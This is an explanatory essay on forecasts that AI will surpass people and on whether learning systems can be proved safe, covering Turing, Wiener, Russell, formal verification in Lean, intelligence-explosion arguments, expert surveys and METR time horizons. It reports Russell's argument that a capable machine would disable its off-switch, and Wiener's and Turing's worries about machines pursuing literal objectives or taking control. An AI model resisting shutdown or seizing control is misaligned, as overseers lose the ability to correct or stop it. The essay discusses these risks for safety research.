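# Whether AI will surpass human abilities, and whether such systems can be proved safe

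## Two claims about machines more capable than people

People who work on the long-term safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often make two claims together. The first is that AI will surpass people at most or all tasks. The second is that, before this happens, people can prove mathematically that learning machines will behave safely or do us good.

Neither claim implies the other. Someone could expect machines to surpass people and think it hopeless to prove them safe, or doubt the forecast and still want a proof about the software in a car. The two claims were brought together by a worry that Alan Turing voiced in 1951 and Norbert Wiener stated more precisely in 1960. More than half a century later, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed proof as the remedy.

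### How the claims met

On 15 May 1951 Turing, a mathematician who had helped to found computer science, gave a talk of about twenty minutes on BBC radio, the third in a series of five by British computing pioneers. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) recounts that the first three speakers disagreed about Ada Lovelace's remark, made a century earlier, that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Douglas Hartree accepted the remark and warned listeners not to suppose that computers think. Max Newman had reservations, because even a program of moderate length could take a course that its author could not predict.

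Turing went further in *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951). He granted that a machine does only what we order it to do, but argued that we need not know what our orders will lead to, any more than someone who plants a seed needs to understand germination. He was inclined to believe that people would eventually find a program that made a computer behave like a brain. Such a machine "might think more intelligently than we do, and then where should we be?" He added that we might keep it subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but that we would still feel greatly humbled. He thought that if the danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within a millennium.

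Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had more evidence to draw on, since machines that learned existed by 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He worried about machines that acted quickly and followed their instructions literally. If a program runs a bottle factory for maximum output, the owner may go bankrupt under a mountain of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained for war on a war game may win on points at the cost of national survival if the game's rules don't reflect what the country actually wants. Wiener warned that when a machine acts too fast for anyone to step in, its makers must make certain beforehand that its purpose is the one "which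 we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from around 2017, Russell quoted both men and drew a research programme from them. He thought Turing's off-switch a poor safeguard. Borrowing an argument from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, he said that a sufficiently capable machine would try to disable the switch, whatever its objective, because it could not achieve that objective once it was off. On Wiener's warning, Russell pointed out that AI, economics, statistics and control theory all study how to achieve objectives but offer little on how to find the right ones. He briefly answered those who thought superhuman machines impossible or too distant to matter, then asked for AI designed so that we are "guaranteed to be happy with the solutions". He proposed a machine that starts out unsure what people want. For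 some simple cases, there was already a theorem that people are better off with such a machine.

So the forecast that AI will surpass human abilities became the reason for wanting proof that such systems are safe. People usually make technology safe by watching it fail and then fixing it, which works only while they can still intervene.

### Agents, objectives and machines that learn

Russell's argument uses a picture of AI on which, he writes, the field has largely settled. An agent is something that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A rational agent picks the actions that it can expect to serve its objective best, and engineers usually express the objective as a number, the reward. In backgammon, to take Russell's example, every position in the middle of the game earns zero, and the final position earns something between −192 and +192, depending on who won, by what margin and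 at what stake. The agent then follows one rule:

    choose actions to maximise the expected value of R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward after the first move, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on. "Expected" means averaged over all possible dice rolls. The rule does not refer to what the designer intended. If the designer leaves something out of the reward, the agent may give up any amount of it for a small gain in what the reward includes, as in Wiener's bottle factory.

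Where the agent's skill comes from is a separate matter. A programmer can write down every rule of play, or can build a machine that learns, which means one whose behaviour comes from adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that a training procedure fits to data. Wiener's account of game-playing machines boils down to two lines:

    score of a move = w₁ × (pieces ahead) + w₂ × (moves open afterwards)
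    after a batch of games: reset w₁ and w₂ to fit the won games better than the lost ones

Suppose a chess program of this sort starts with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.1. A capture that puts it one piece ahead and leaves 5 moves open scores 1.5. A quiet move that leaves the pieces level and 9 moves open scores 0.9, so the program captures. After some defeats, w₂ has risen to 0.3, though nobody has edited the program's code. The capture now scores 2.5 and the quiet move 2.7, so the program makes the quiet move in the same position.

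In a bank's software, a programmer writes that a withdrawal larger than the balance must fail, and anyone who reads code can find that line. The chess program's code contains only the recipe for getting the weights, so its moves depend on weights that came from the games. With two weights, a patient reader can still work out the consequences by hand. A modern neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, can have hundreds of billions of weights, few of which correspond to anything with a name like "pieces ahead", and its code is a fairly short recipe for multiplying and adding them. Anyone with access can inspect all the code and weights and still have almost no idea how the system will behave. Wiener foresaw this problem when the machines were tiny, writing that the technique takes away designers' effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its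 conclusions.

Newman's remark on the radio was about ordinary programs, which can also surprise the people who write them. But a programmer has a reason for each line of an ordinary program and can write those reasons down, whereas nobody had a reason for setting a particular weight in a network to 0.0137. This matters for proofs because the classical way to prove something about a program begins with the programmer's reasons.

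### Proving something about a program

People trust most software because it has been tested on examples and fixed where it failed. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, considered this practice a "mathematical disgrace". In *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985), a talk he had last given in 1962, he argued that a program is a mathematical object and that trying it on examples is like checking a theorem by substituting numbers. He said programmers should instead prove that the program meets its specification and have a computer check the proof.

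A routine for sorting numbers is small enough to show everything that this involves. The first step is to state the requirement that, for any input list, the output contains the same numbers, each as often as before, in ascending order. The requirement must cover both the contents and the order, because a routine that always returned an empty list would satisfy a requirement for ascending order alone.

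If the list is empty, the program returns it. Otherwise, it sets the first number aside, sorts the rest by the same method, and then inserts the first number immediately after all the smaller ones.

The proof is by induction on the length of the list. An empty list is already in order. Now suppose the routine correctly sorts every list of n numbers. Given n + 1 numbers, it sets one aside, sorts the other n, and puts the missing number back where everything before it is smaller and everything after it is at least as large. The whole list is then in order, with nothing lost or added, so the routine also works for n + 1 numbers. Since it works for an empty list, it works for a list of any length.

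Last comes a checker, a person or a program that goes through the argument and confirms that each step follows from what came before.

Testing cannot match this proof. Twenty different numbers can come in about 2.4 quintillion orders, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need 77 years to test them all. The proof covers all of those orders, and lists of every other length too. Computer scientists call this formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement in every case the proof covers.

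In June 1949, at a conference in Cambridge, Turing presented one of the first proofs that a program is correct. The program was a routine that computes n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) using only additions. Leroy (2021) reproduces the paper in *How can we reason about software?*. Turing asked the programmer to write down assertions about the states that the machine can reach, such as that a particular storage line holds r! whenever the routine reaches a particular point. A checker can then verify the assertions one at a time and in any order, just as a long addition is easier to check when the total of each column is written down. To show that the routine eventually stops, the programmer also names a quantity that shrinks at every step and reaches zero at the end. Wiedijk (2016) writes in *A large routine* that these are still the main concepts behind the best known approach.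 They also depend on a programmer who knows what each part of the routine is for, and a trained network has no such programmer.

Checking proofs by hand is slow, and people make mistakes. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof with a small trusted program called the kernel. The most important one for AI is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates it to 2013. The textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean* explains that users must justify every inference and every step of a calculation, all the way down to basic axioms. De Moura's *Lean* (2026) gives a simple example. A number n is odd if there is a whole number k for which n = 2k + 1. If a user tries to prove that 3 is odd with k = 1, the kernel accepts the proof. If the user gives k = 2 instead, the kernel rejects it, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

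It doesn't matter who or what came up with the value of k. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare the arrangement to cryptography, where a verifier checks a certificate from an untrusted prover. An AI can search for the proof, and the search can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable, as long as the kernel is sound.

### Every proof starts with an "if"

"So long as the kernel is sound" is an assumption, and there are always more. Turing's proof had one that he mentioned and set aside. He wrote that the routine delivers n! provided that the result is less than 2⁴⁰, "but this condition has been ignored". The limit came from the hardware, which stored numbers in words of 40 binary digits. 14! is about 87 billion and fits, but 15! is about 1.3 trillion and does not, so the machine's answer is wrong at n = 15 even though the mathematics is correct.

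Modern tools have a separate place for the conditions. In *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, Filliâtre redid the example in a verification tool called Why3. His version opens with a "requires" line, which says that n must be at least zero, and an "ensures" line, which says that the result is n!. It still doesn't include the 2⁴⁰ limit, because it uses mathematical integers, which have no maximum.

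The sorting proof also has an unstated assumption that if one entry is not smaller than another, it is at least as large. Computer arithmetic includes a special value, "not a number", which results from dividing zero by zero and counts as neither smaller than anything nor at least as large. When the routine is given the list 3, not-a-number, 1, it returns the list unchanged, with the 3 still ahead of the 1.

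A much larger example comes from early 2026, when an AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. De Moura presents the result as holding for every possible input, but the theorem he prints covers only data smaller than one gigabyte. A blog post of April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, reports on an AI agent that attacked the program with nearly 106 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the code that the proofs covered, which is remarkable for software of this kind, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, which no proof covered. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code on which every compiled Lean program runs and whose correctness the proofs depend on. When a program requested close to 2⁶⁴ bytes of memory, the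 runtime added 24 to the figure, the sum overflowed the machine's word, and the program got about 23 bytes, the same sort of error that Turing had dismissed in 1949.

Kernels can have bugs too. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) used Lean to prove parts of Lean's own kernel correct, and the work exposed a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a false statement pass as proved. The bug has since been fixed, and Lean now has several independent kernels, so users don't have to rely on just one.

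No checker can test the assumption that the requirement expresses what people meant. De Moura concedes that a person must still read the formal statement and confirm it. Wiener's warning applies here because a requirement is also a purpose that someone puts into a machine. Asking for "ascending order" without "the same numbers" leaves out part of what people wanted, as the bottle factory's goal did.

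All these proofs show that a property holds if certain assumptions hold. If an assumption fails, the proof is still valid but no longer guarantees that the system has the property. The assumptions for a sorting routine are few and mostly easy to check, but those for a machine that learns and acts among people may have to cover the data, the physical surroundings and the people themselves. Russell openly described his own designs as provably beneficial "under certain reasonable (if not strictly true) assumptions".

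Two questions remain. The first is whether AI will surpass people at most or all tasks, and how strong the grounds are for expecting this soon. The second is whether anyone can prove, before that happens, that a machine that learns will behave safely or to our benefit, using assumptions that are true of the world in which it will run.

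## What it means for AI to surpass people, and the argument that it will

"AI will surpass people" can mean several things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

Machines have long beaten people at single tasks. A pocket calculator outdoes everyone at long division, and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Human-level AI is a far bigger step, because it means AI that can do every task, or nearly every cognitive task, at least as well as people. Cognitive tasks exclude physical work such as plastering a wall, so a forecast that includes physical work is about something harder to achieve. Doing every job is different again, because employers care about cost as well as quality, and because some jobs call for a person. A parish, for example, might keep its vicar even if a machine could write better sermons.

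In a 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a stricter definition that requires the AI to substantially surpass people in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones.

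So far the argument has been about ability rather than power. In 1951 Turing went from one to the other in a couple of sentences, quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012). He said thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and so people should expect them to take control at some stage. But greater ability doesn't always bring control, since many kings have ruled subjects who were better than them at nearly everything.

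Suppose a system can prove theorems that the best mathematicians can't, but can't reliably return a pair of shoes to a shop. It has surpassed people at one kind of task. If returning shoes counts as a task, it isn't human-level AI, though a definition that requires only "nearly every cognitive task" leaves open how many such failures are allowed. It isn't a superintelligence, and it couldn't fully replace a mathematician whose job includes organising a conference. It could still be dangerous, because a system that is good at persuading or paying people can get them to do the tasks it can't.

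Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, counts a machine as AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human. This definition doesn't settle whether the theorem prover counts until someone decides how to weigh its ability with theorems against its ability with shoes. MIRI expects weak AIs to have this strange mix of skills, so it doesn't think AI will pass through a "human-level" stage. It therefore usually helps to specify an ability before asking whether AI has surpassed people at it.

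### The argument

The case for expecting machines to overtake people eventually has four premises:

1. Human thought is a physical process that some machine could match.
2. The human level is no ceiling, because people can speed machines up, copy them and give them more memory.
3. People have strong incentives to keep improving AI.
4. Nothing stops the work.

If all four are true, machines will eventually surpass people at most or all tasks. "Eventually" could mean ten years or three hundred. Chalmers gives a slightly different version of the argument, in which "before long" means "within centuries". He also adds the condition "absent defeaters", where defeaters are things like a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban.

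### Could a machine match human thought?

Chalmers gives two reasons to think so. First, every organ of the body, including the brain, appears to be a machine whose parts interact according to laws, so a close enough simulation of a brain would behave much as the brain does. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, ought to be able to produce it faster. Chalmers admits that evolution might have needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for anyone to repeat.

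Some philosophers, including John Searle, reply that even a perfect simulation might understand nothing. This hardly matters for a forecast about abilities, because a machine that writes better proofs than we do has surpassed us at writing proofs, whether or not it understands them.

*Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas, 1961) made a more direct attack, using a theorem about arithmetic to argue that minds are not machines. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent set of rules for proving statements of arithmetic, a sentence that amounts to "these rules cannot prove this sentence". (Consistent rules never prove both a statement and its denial.) If the rules proved the sentence, they would contradict themselves. So they don't prove it, and the sentence is true. Lucas argued that a machine is a set of rules in physical form, so each consistent machine that can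 do simple arithmetic has a sentence like this, which we can see is true but the machine can't produce as true. An engineer can add the missing sentence, but the result is a different machine with a new missing sentence.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets out the main objections. We can see that the Gödel sentence is true only if we know that the rules are consistent, and Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this sort can't prove its own consistency. Paul Benacerraf added that the rules behind a human mind might be so complicated that nobody could work out their Gödel sentence. C. H. Whiteley replied with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but nobody would conclude that the rest of us have a kind of mind that Lucas lacked.

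The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and again in 1994. In the summary quoted in Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*, he supposes that some formal system captures all his reasoning. He knows that his reasoning is sound, so the system is sound, and it stays sound if he adds the assumption that he is that system. He therefore knows that the enlarged system's Gödel sentence is true. The enlarged system can't prove that sentence, so he is not the original system after all. The weak step is his claim to know that his reasoning is sound, which few people who have found a mistake in their own work would make about themselves. Penrose concluded that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can imitate. Even if he is right, Chalmers points out, engineers could try to build machines that use the same processes.

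Even if Lucas was right, his argument barely weakens the forecast that AI will surpass people, and he more or less said so. He granted that a machine might do better than a mind "in nearly all respects" and called the question it cannot answer "rather niggling". He wanted to show that minds and machines differ, and he thought a single sentence of arithmetic was enough to do that.

Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of early AI, held that only novices follow explicit rules, whereas experts see what matters in a situation without being able to write down how. In a 2007 paper he returned to his old example of betting on a horse race. A gambler normally looks at the horse's age, its past performance and the jockey, but now and then the decisive fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. People recognise that such facts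 are relevant when they come across them, but no programmer could list them all in advance. Dreyfus thought that people can do this because things matter to us, as creatures with bodies and needs, and that a program would therefore need "a model of a body very much like ours".

Dreyfus lost to a chess computer in 1967, but he had never said, as a popular story claims, that computers would never play good chess. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, found that he had argued that a computer couldn't in practice search every line of play, and that experts couldn't turn their know-how into rules for it. Martin and Williams think he missed another option, which was to use the experts' skill without anyone having to put it into words. Deep Blue did this with 700,000 stored grandmaster games. When a position had come up before, the program gave extra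 credit to moves that strong players had chosen and won with.

Today's chatbots learn from written text in a loosely similar way, on a vastly larger scale. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) extends the point to robots, where rule-based programming repeatedly stalled and the breakthroughs came from trial and error and from imitating people. Dreyfus may well have been right about rules, but machines that learn don't need anyone to write rules for them. Errands such as returning shoes are still harder than chess in one respect, because people rarely record how they do them.

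*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a later critique in his tradition, grants that neural networks deal with uncertainty, which is a matter of probabilities, but denies that they deal with ambiguity, which on this view takes judgment by someone with something at stake. This is mainly an objection to how networks handle context. To count against the forecast, it would have to identify tasks that machines will keep doing worse than people and explain why more training won't help.

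### Is the human level a ceiling?

Chalmers thinks it unlikely that evolution has only recently reached the upper limit of possible intelligence. MIRI points to advantages that computers have over brains. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and computers can have far more working memory. The human birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, and so the size of its brain, but a company can sometimes get ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Once one copy of a program has learned something, all the others can have it, whereas every surgeon has to train from the beginning.

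MIRI's most striking example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that went from no knowledge of the board game Go to playing better than any human in three days. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, though, so the program could play as many practice games against itself as it needed. The example is good evidence that human skill at Go was far below the limit, but weaker evidence about work whose success can't be judged quickly.

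Some methods can't take AI past the human level. Chalmers notes that a better simulation of a brain is still only a simulation of that brain, and he doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence. He expects learning methods to be easier to extend. But speed often determines who does a task better.

Another objection is that intelligence isn't one quantity, so there is no "human level" to exceed. Chalmers responds by restating his argument in terms of particular capacities, such as programming or scientific reasoning. We can likewise ask of each task whether people are already as good as anything could be. At noughts and crosses they are, since a careful child can play perfectly and no machine can do better than draw with her. But there is no sign that people have reached such a limit in proving theorems or diagnosing illnesses. The objection does weaken inferences from one ability to another.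 People who are good at mathematics tend to be good at other mental work, but that correlation may not hold in machines, so AI could surpass us at different tasks decades apart.

### Will people keep going?

In the lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2019) put the present value of human-level AI at about $13,500 trillion, more than a hundred times the world's economic output that year. Even if that figure is badly wrong, the financial incentive to build such systems is large. Each advance also opens new markets, which pay for further research.

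Some companies will stop at specialised tools, because a hospital that wants software to read scans doesn't need it to do anything else. But the leading AI companies, as MIRI points out, openly aim for AI general enough to do anything a person can do.

AI systems could run short of resources such as energy. Chalmers observes that most feedback loops in nature stop for this reason, though he expects the foreseeable supply to last for many generations of machines. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so thinking as well as a person can't inherently require much power. But today's computers are much less efficient, and shortages of chips or electricity could cause long delays.

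People might also decide to stop developing AI. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of motivation, in which he includes deliberate prevention. He once asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether their government might block research on smarter-than-human AI. They thought it wouldn't, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build such AI first.

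Russell has been more hopeful that scientists can restrain themselves. His example is a 1975 workshop at Asilomar in California, where, as he tells it, molecular biologists decided against genetically engineering humans. The workshop was mostly about the safety of laboratory work with spliced DNA, and the biologists didn't have trillions of dollars to gain by going ahead. The restraint also hasn't been perfect. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genes he had edited. Still, the premise that "nothing stops the work" is a prediction about what people will choose. MIRI accepts most of the argument and campaigns for governments to stop the work.

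### "Impossible" and "too soon"

Russell criticizes AI researchers who call human-level AI impossible. He compares them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and assures the passengers that the bus will run out of petrol first. He also recalls that on 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, called it "moonshine" to expect power from the transformation of atoms. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

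The story shows that an eminent expert can be wrong about what is possible, even at the worst moment. It doesn't show that sceptics about AI are wrong, since experts were right to call perpetual motion impossible. But physicists in 1933 already knew that atoms held a great deal of energy and lacked only a way to get it out. Similarly, the human brain proves that intelligence can exist.

Even so, we can't infer from this when AI will surpass people. Physicists worked out in the 1930s how fusion powers the stars, but no fusion plant was producing commercial electricity by the end of the century.

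Russell compares AI to an asteroid to argue that it isn't too soon to worry. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2066, nobody would suggest waiting until 2065 to act, because when to start depends on how long the solution takes. That seems right, and it is a good answer to people who would ignore the risk because it is far off. It is a weaker answer to those who say we don't yet know enough to do useful work. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit and have some idea of how to deflect it, whereas people who start early on AI safety may be preparing for a kind of machine that nobody ends up building.

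### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, expected machines to overtake people abruptly rather than through a century of steady work by human engineers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He thought it would probably arrive before 2000 and guessed, more accurately, that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

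Good's conclusion needs a premise that the argument for eventual surpassing can do without. Chalmers calls it the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of machines designs the next, and count the first designer's intelligence as 1. A lot depends on whether the gains hold up or shrink:

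    gains stay at 10%:      1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × …       passes 100 at the 49th generation
    gains halve each time:  1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …    never reaches 1.22

In both cases every machine is better than its designer, but only the first is an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, treats this as a question about how much more intelligent AI becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve AI.

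Chalmers leans towards the first case. He remarks that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. This is one example, chosen because it turned out well, and Turing built on plenty of other people's mathematics. Research can also get harder as the easy improvements run out, which would shrink the gains even if each designer were cleverer than the last.

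The argument also assumes that AI would improve quickly. In 1996 Yudkowsky imagined machines that double computing speed every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the designers now think twice as fast, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. He later dropped the estimate, and physics rules out infinitely many doublings. Well before reaching physical limits, even fast designers would be slowed by the time it takes to build chip factories.

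However, Chalmers points out that a system far below human level overall could set off an intelligence explosion if it was good enough at improving itself or designing successors. The theorem prover that can't return the shoes might do this if it were as good at AI research as it is at proving theorems. Chalmers was unsure whether any system less intelligent than people would have that ability.

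## How forecasts have fared, and what AI can do in late 2026

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist who had helped to found AI, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". By 1985 they plainly could not. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A program settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question that had defeated some very good mathematicians, in 1996, and Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

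Simon had reasons for his optimism. He and Newell had helped to write the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. Things everyone can do, such as recognising a face, turned out to be much harder to program, though it was natural to suppose they would be easier, since few people can prove such theorems.

### Asking many experts

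Later researchers polled large groups instead of relying on one person's judgment. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: people at two sets of conferences, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most-cited AI researchers. They asked each person for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, assuming that science continued without major disruption.

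The median year for a 50% chance was 2040. The mean was 2081, because people could pick any year up to 5000 and a few picked very late ones. The median was also 2040 among visitors to conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a common name for roughly human-level AI), who presumably already took the subject seriously. It was 2050 among the Greek association's members.

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran larger surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, about 15% of those invited. All had published at one of six leading venues. Grace's team asked some of them to estimate when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They were to consider what would be feasible rather than what firms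 would adopt, and to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would reach that point by 2047.

Other respondents estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answer was 2116. The 69-year gap between these dates is hard to explain, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Perhaps "occupation" made people picture everything a surgeon or plumber does, whereas "task" made them think of a benchmark. People also gave later dates when they were given a year and asked for a probability than when they were given a probability and asked for a year.

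*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that the answer for "every task" had been 2060 in the 2022 survey, so it moved 13 years earlier in a single year. Enthusiasts may also be more likely to reply, and nobody has a track record at predicting AGI, since it can only arrive once. The surveys are decent evidence that AI researchers take the prospect seriously, but poor evidence for any particular year.

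The newest expert poll on timing comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which consists of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel estimated when AI would outperform the top tenth of specialists at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what people cost. The median answer was 2050, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on how to score AI forecasts.

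That is later than the 2023 survey's 2047, even though the target excludes physical work, allows failure at a tenth of the rest and permits a much higher price. The higher standard of quality and the choice of panellists may each explain some of the difference. The panellists also answered before most of the results described below.

Lee contrasts LEAP with the *State of AI Report 2026*, an investor's annual review. The report predicted in October that AGI would arrive in 2027 but didn't define AGI, so the prediction will be hard to grade. It did grade ten predictions from the year before, counting two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

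### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts about the next year or two can now be checked, and their accuracy has varied a good deal between groups. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had greatly underestimated the pace. AI experts had done better but still underestimated it, and Todd found that his own numbers from March 2025 had been too low as well. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic. Someone who expected what they promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done well.

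*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September. It marked one as correct, the prediction that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and the suggestion by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would soon outperform them.

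These results are compatible. The ledger's compilers look for the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the boldest, and they count a prediction that comes true three months late as a miss. Five cases is also very few. Both sources suggest expecting developments later than company leaders predict, but Todd's comparison implies a delay of months or a year rather than decades.

### How METR measures progress

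The most quoted measure in AI is the time horizon. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

METR's researchers start with a set of tasks, mostly in software, that have clear criteria for success. They time skilled people on the tasks, then have an AI model attempt each one. Models do well on tasks that take people two minutes and badly on those that take people weeks, so the researchers fit a falling curve to the results:

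    chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, b sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the number METR publishes. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/(1 + 1), or one half, which is why the full name for h is the 50% time horizon.

People often misread this number. In episode 47 of the AXRP podcast (2026), the METR researcher David Rein explained how to interpret the horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The horizon measures how long a person would need, not how long the model worked, and the model may be much quicker. The model also can't be relied on for every shorter task. If b were 0.6, a value chosen for illustration, the model would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take people about 29 minutes, and 95% of the time only on those that take about two minutes.

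METR reported on 20 November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The best public models reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour on an easier set of tasks in March 2025. On coding and optimisation, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

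One weakness of these numbers is that they rely on uncertain estimates of how long tasks take people. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis in November with this uncertainty included. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, because an error that scales all the horizons equally doesn't change their growth rate. An uneven error could still change it, for instance if METR had timed better engineers on the harder tasks.

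Equal multiples of time also aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for the systems than two-minute ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains, so some of the earlier progress was less impressive than it looked on the chart. Above 30 minutes, where today's models are, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to the straight line that METR assumes.

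### Running the trend forward

Suppose the doubling time stays at 3.6 months. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so:

    in November 2027:       27 × 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks
    to reach 2,000 hours:   2,000 / 27 ≈ 74, which is about 6.2 doublings
                            6.2 × 3.6 months ≈ 22 months, so autumn 2028

By this estimate, within two years AI would complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person a year. If today's horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date moves by only about four months. The doubling time matters far more. METR's original data, from 2019 to 2025, showed a doubling every seven months, which would put the date in mid-2030.

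The calculation assumes that whatever has driven progress, including fast-growing spending on computing power, continues at the same pace. It also treats a year-long task as a longer version of a three-day one, although people who spend a year on a project also have to work out what the client wants and start again when the plan turns out to be wrong. Nobody has shown that the curve extends that far, and it would be very expensive to time enough people on year-long tasks to find out. The 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers, which much of people's work doesn't have.

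### Open problems in mathematics

Simon and Newell's forecast about theorems has now come true many times over. In 2026 AI settled problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

One was the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Near any point, such a map stretches or squeezes volumes by some factor (strictly, a number called the Jacobian determinant). The conjecture was that if this factor is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial map can always undo the first. By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample, so the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) remarked that the counterexample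 is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. To check it, one calculates the determinant and confirms that two different inputs give the same output, which means that no other map can undo this one.

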